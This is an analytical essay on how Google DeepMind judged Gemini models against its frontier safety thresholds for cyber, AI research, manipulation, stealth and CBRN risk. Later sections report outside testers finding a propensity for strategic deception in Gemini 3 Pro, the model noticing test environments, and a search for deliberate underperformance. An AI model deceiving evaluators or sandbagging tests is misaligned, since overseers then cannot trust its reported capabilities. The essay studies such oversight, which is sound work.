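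Google DeepMind does not appear to have declared that any Gemini model has reached a CCL or a TCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. ConductAtlas records that Gemini 3.1 Pro received extra cyber testing because Gemini 3 Pro had passed the same threshold, and that Google kept its CBRN and cyber safeguards in place. Google probably assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 3.0 of the framework.

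Google judged Gemini 4 Argon under version 3.1 and could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model was approaching the CBRN CCL for biological information and the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Its verdict on Deep Think was stronger, because it could not rule out that Deep Think had already reached the CCL. For Argon, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

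### What the cyber scores measure

Google tests for cyber uplift with hacking tasks that cover four skills: gathering information about a target, building tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. The hard tasks are at the level of an experienced professional. By Google's count, the best Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. On two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

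A model solves a task if at least one of its attempts succeeds, so the score depends on how many attempts Google allows. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of getting credit after *N* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 40% after 50 and 63% after 100. Google gave some older models 10 to 30 attempts, Deep Think 50 on hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 75. These differences may explain why Google reported 4 of 12 for Deep Think in August but credited the 2.5 models with 6 of 12 in November. They don't explain Gemini 3 Pro's jump to 11, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts. But Gemini 3 Pro had more tools, including web search, and more steps per attempt. Google warns that these changes rule out a strict comparison between models, and says it would rather measure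 the newest models accurately than keep old tests unchanged.

The 13 newer tasks each simulate a whole attack in several stages, such as studying a target, exploiting a weakness, exploring the network and exploiting a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which is why Google placed it below the CCL despite its near-perfect score on the older set. This result is good evidence that the model could not reliably carry out long attacks alone, but weaker evidence about uplift, since a person could take over where the model gets stuck.

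The tests fit the cyber definition from version 2.0 better than the one in force. Google based its threat model for Gemini 3 Pro on at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. To find the average cost reduction for attackers, its staff divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two experts what each phase cost, and estimated how much of it AI could automate. Two months earlier, Google had replaced cost with expected harm in the definition. Its staff must therefore have had some way to estimate added harm from cheaper attacks, but Google has not published it.

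When Google dropped the level for automated attacks, it also stopped reporting the tests that went with it. Its August 2025 card for Deep Think included 102 tasks on autonomous hacking. Its November report on Gemini 3 Pro had none, because Google thought they added little to the skills tests. Gemini 3 Pro's failure on the newer tasks suggests that it would not have reached the old automation level either. But those tasks may be harder than attacks on the weakly defended organisations that the level covered, so the model could still have reached it.

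### An alert that keeps sounding

Four models passed the cyber alert threshold between March 2025 and the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google judged each to be below the CCL, so a reader might reasonably take a fifth alert less seriously.

Version 3.1 allows Google to move a threshold, and the cyber tests show why that can be useful. Once a model solves 11 of the 12 tasks in the old set, its score will hardly differ from a stronger successor's, but a threshold on the newer set could still give useful warning.

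Google could misuse the new provision by moving the threshold every time a model passes it, so that the alert never leads to anything. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google spoke of adjusting the threshold if progress had made its safety margin inadequate, which would normally mean an earlier alert. The new provision also allows a later alert. Google could guard against misuse by publishing the old threshold, the new threshold and the reason for each change.

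### The research tests and the word "can"

Google assesses both research levels with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that take people several hours each. Google leaves out two that need internet access. A score of 1 matches a carefully prepared human solution. Deep Think's average of 0.96 fell short of the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two of the five tasks, and similarly on the rest. If a 2.5 model had scored 0.96 on every task, doubling two of the scores would raise its average to about 1.34. Google still called Gemini 3 Pro's total "substantially below" the threshold. On this rough estimate, a model can do clearly better than the human solutions without causing an alert. That may be sensible, because the tasks are short and self-contained, unlike most research. Google may also have set a higher threshold for the newer model,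 but outsiders cannot check this.

Google's reasoning about the acceleration level hardly changed when the definition did. It judged Deep Think under the wording "can or has been used" and concluded that the model was probably below the level because it had not reached the alert threshold for automation. It judged Gemini 3 Pro under "has been used" alone, but again used RE-Bench results to argue that the model was "not yet capable" of substantially accelerating AI progress. The argument is valid under both wordings, because a model that cannot speed up research cannot have been used to do so.

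The rewording therefore did not change this verdict, and it will matter only once a model scores well enough that its potential is in doubt.

### Manipulation and instrumental reasoning

Google based its verdict on harmful manipulation on a smaller study than the nine experiments its researchers later published. It recruited 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to the model and 189 read cards instead. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this did not count towards the verdict. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the alert threshold.

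Both models had the same total scores on the tests of situational awareness and stealth. From these scores, Google inferred that each was below Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, and therefore also below Level 2. Since the stealth TCL is worded almost identically to Level 1, Gemini 3 Pro would presumably have been below the TCL too.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness. This reasoning fits the level's definition, which concerns ability rather than inclination.

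### Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN result under other wordings

The CBRN results are the best test of whether rewording a level can change how a model is judged. Deep Think passed the alert threshold under version 2.0. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not pass it under version 3.0, although it seemed to know at least as much. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology laboratory work, and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

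| Wording | Most relevant finding on Gemini 3 Pro | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur level, 1.0 | Little and sometimes negative benefit for less trained users | Below the level |
| Expert level, 1.0 | Saved time for trained users, but offered little that was new | Below the level |
| CBRN uplift 1, 2.0 | Accurate science, but too little detail for a low-resourced actor to act on | Probably below the level, but perhaps above the alert threshold |
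| CBRN uplift level 1, 3.0 and 3.1 | Saved time was not enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Below the level and the alert threshold, as Google found |
| CBRN uplift TCL, 3.1 | "Moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear areas | Unclear |

The verdict on the CCL would probably have been the same under version 2.0, which required a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause a mass casualty event. Help that mainly saves time would be unlikely to meet that definition. But Google placed Deep Think at the alert threshold because it had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages, and by that reasoning a model with equal or better test scores would very likely have reached the threshold too.

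Google links the change to the new framework. It says Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under version 3.0, which it calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It also says it has updated its methods to assess added harm more directly, whereas it previously looked mainly at capability in isolation.

Another possible explanation is that the evidence changed. Experts who tested Deep Think reported substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, while those who tested Gemini 3 Pro found minimal uplift in all four CBRN areas. If both groups had asked the same questions in the same way, Gemini 3 Pro might not have reached the old threshold either. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial of novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the trial that Hong and colleagues later published. Those results would have given Google a reason to expect less real-world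 harm from a knowledgeable model, however the threshold was worded.

Google changed the definition, the methods and the model at the same time, so the published results don't show how much each change mattered. I think the new framework was at least part of the cause, mainly because Google says so. This is evidence that the alert for CBRN is triggered later, but much weaker evidence that the CCL itself is, since Google ultimately judged that neither model had reached it.

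Google launched Deep Think on 1 August 2025, published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September, and announced in November that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the CCL. It did not say whether that analysis used the old definition of the CCL or the new one, so the rewording, rather than further study, may have settled the doubt.

Google had to prepare a safety case for Deep Think because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. It kept CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the framework's rules for CCLs no longer required them. Users may have noticed no change, but later managers who wanted to save money could remove the safeguards from a similar model without breaking those rules.

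The TCL might have restored part of the duty. The outside testers rated the model's potential for misuse as minimal, moderate, significant or catastrophic, whereas the TCL is based on the size of the attack. A model with moderate potential to help with a radiological attack could therefore still create a material risk of significant harm, even though "moderate" is below "significant" on the testers' scale.

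### What outsiders cannot check

Google publishes many scores for these models but no numerical alert thresholds, so readers can see that solving 11 of 12 hacking tasks was enough for an alert but not whether solving 5 would have been. After an alert, experts judge whether the model has reached the CCL, and Google keeps most of their reasoning private. This secrecy is well justified in the CBRN domain, where a detailed account of the hardest steps in an attack could help an attacker. It is less justified for RE-Bench, which consists of ordinary research tasks.

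Google also ran some tests on models slightly different from the ones it released. It ran its full CBRN tests and its stealth tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then used general capability tests and limited extra CBRN testing to conclude that the final version was not materially different. For Deep Think, it tested a preliminary version with a different prompt. Google thought these differences did not matter, and they may not have, but small differences are harder to dismiss when a model is close to a threshold.

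Gemini 3 Pro sometimes noticed that it was in an artificial environment. Google searched its written reasoning for signs that it had deliberately underperformed and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search could have missed underperformance that the model didn't write about.

Full reports are also scarce. On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind listed a detailed safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and referred readers to shorter model cards for summaries, so the later report on Argon is welcome. Google could make the older verdicts easier to check, with little downside, by publishing the alert thresholds of tests it has since replaced. The thresholds for the older hacking tasks would let outsiders see how far each of the four models exceeded them, and would be of little use to an attacker.
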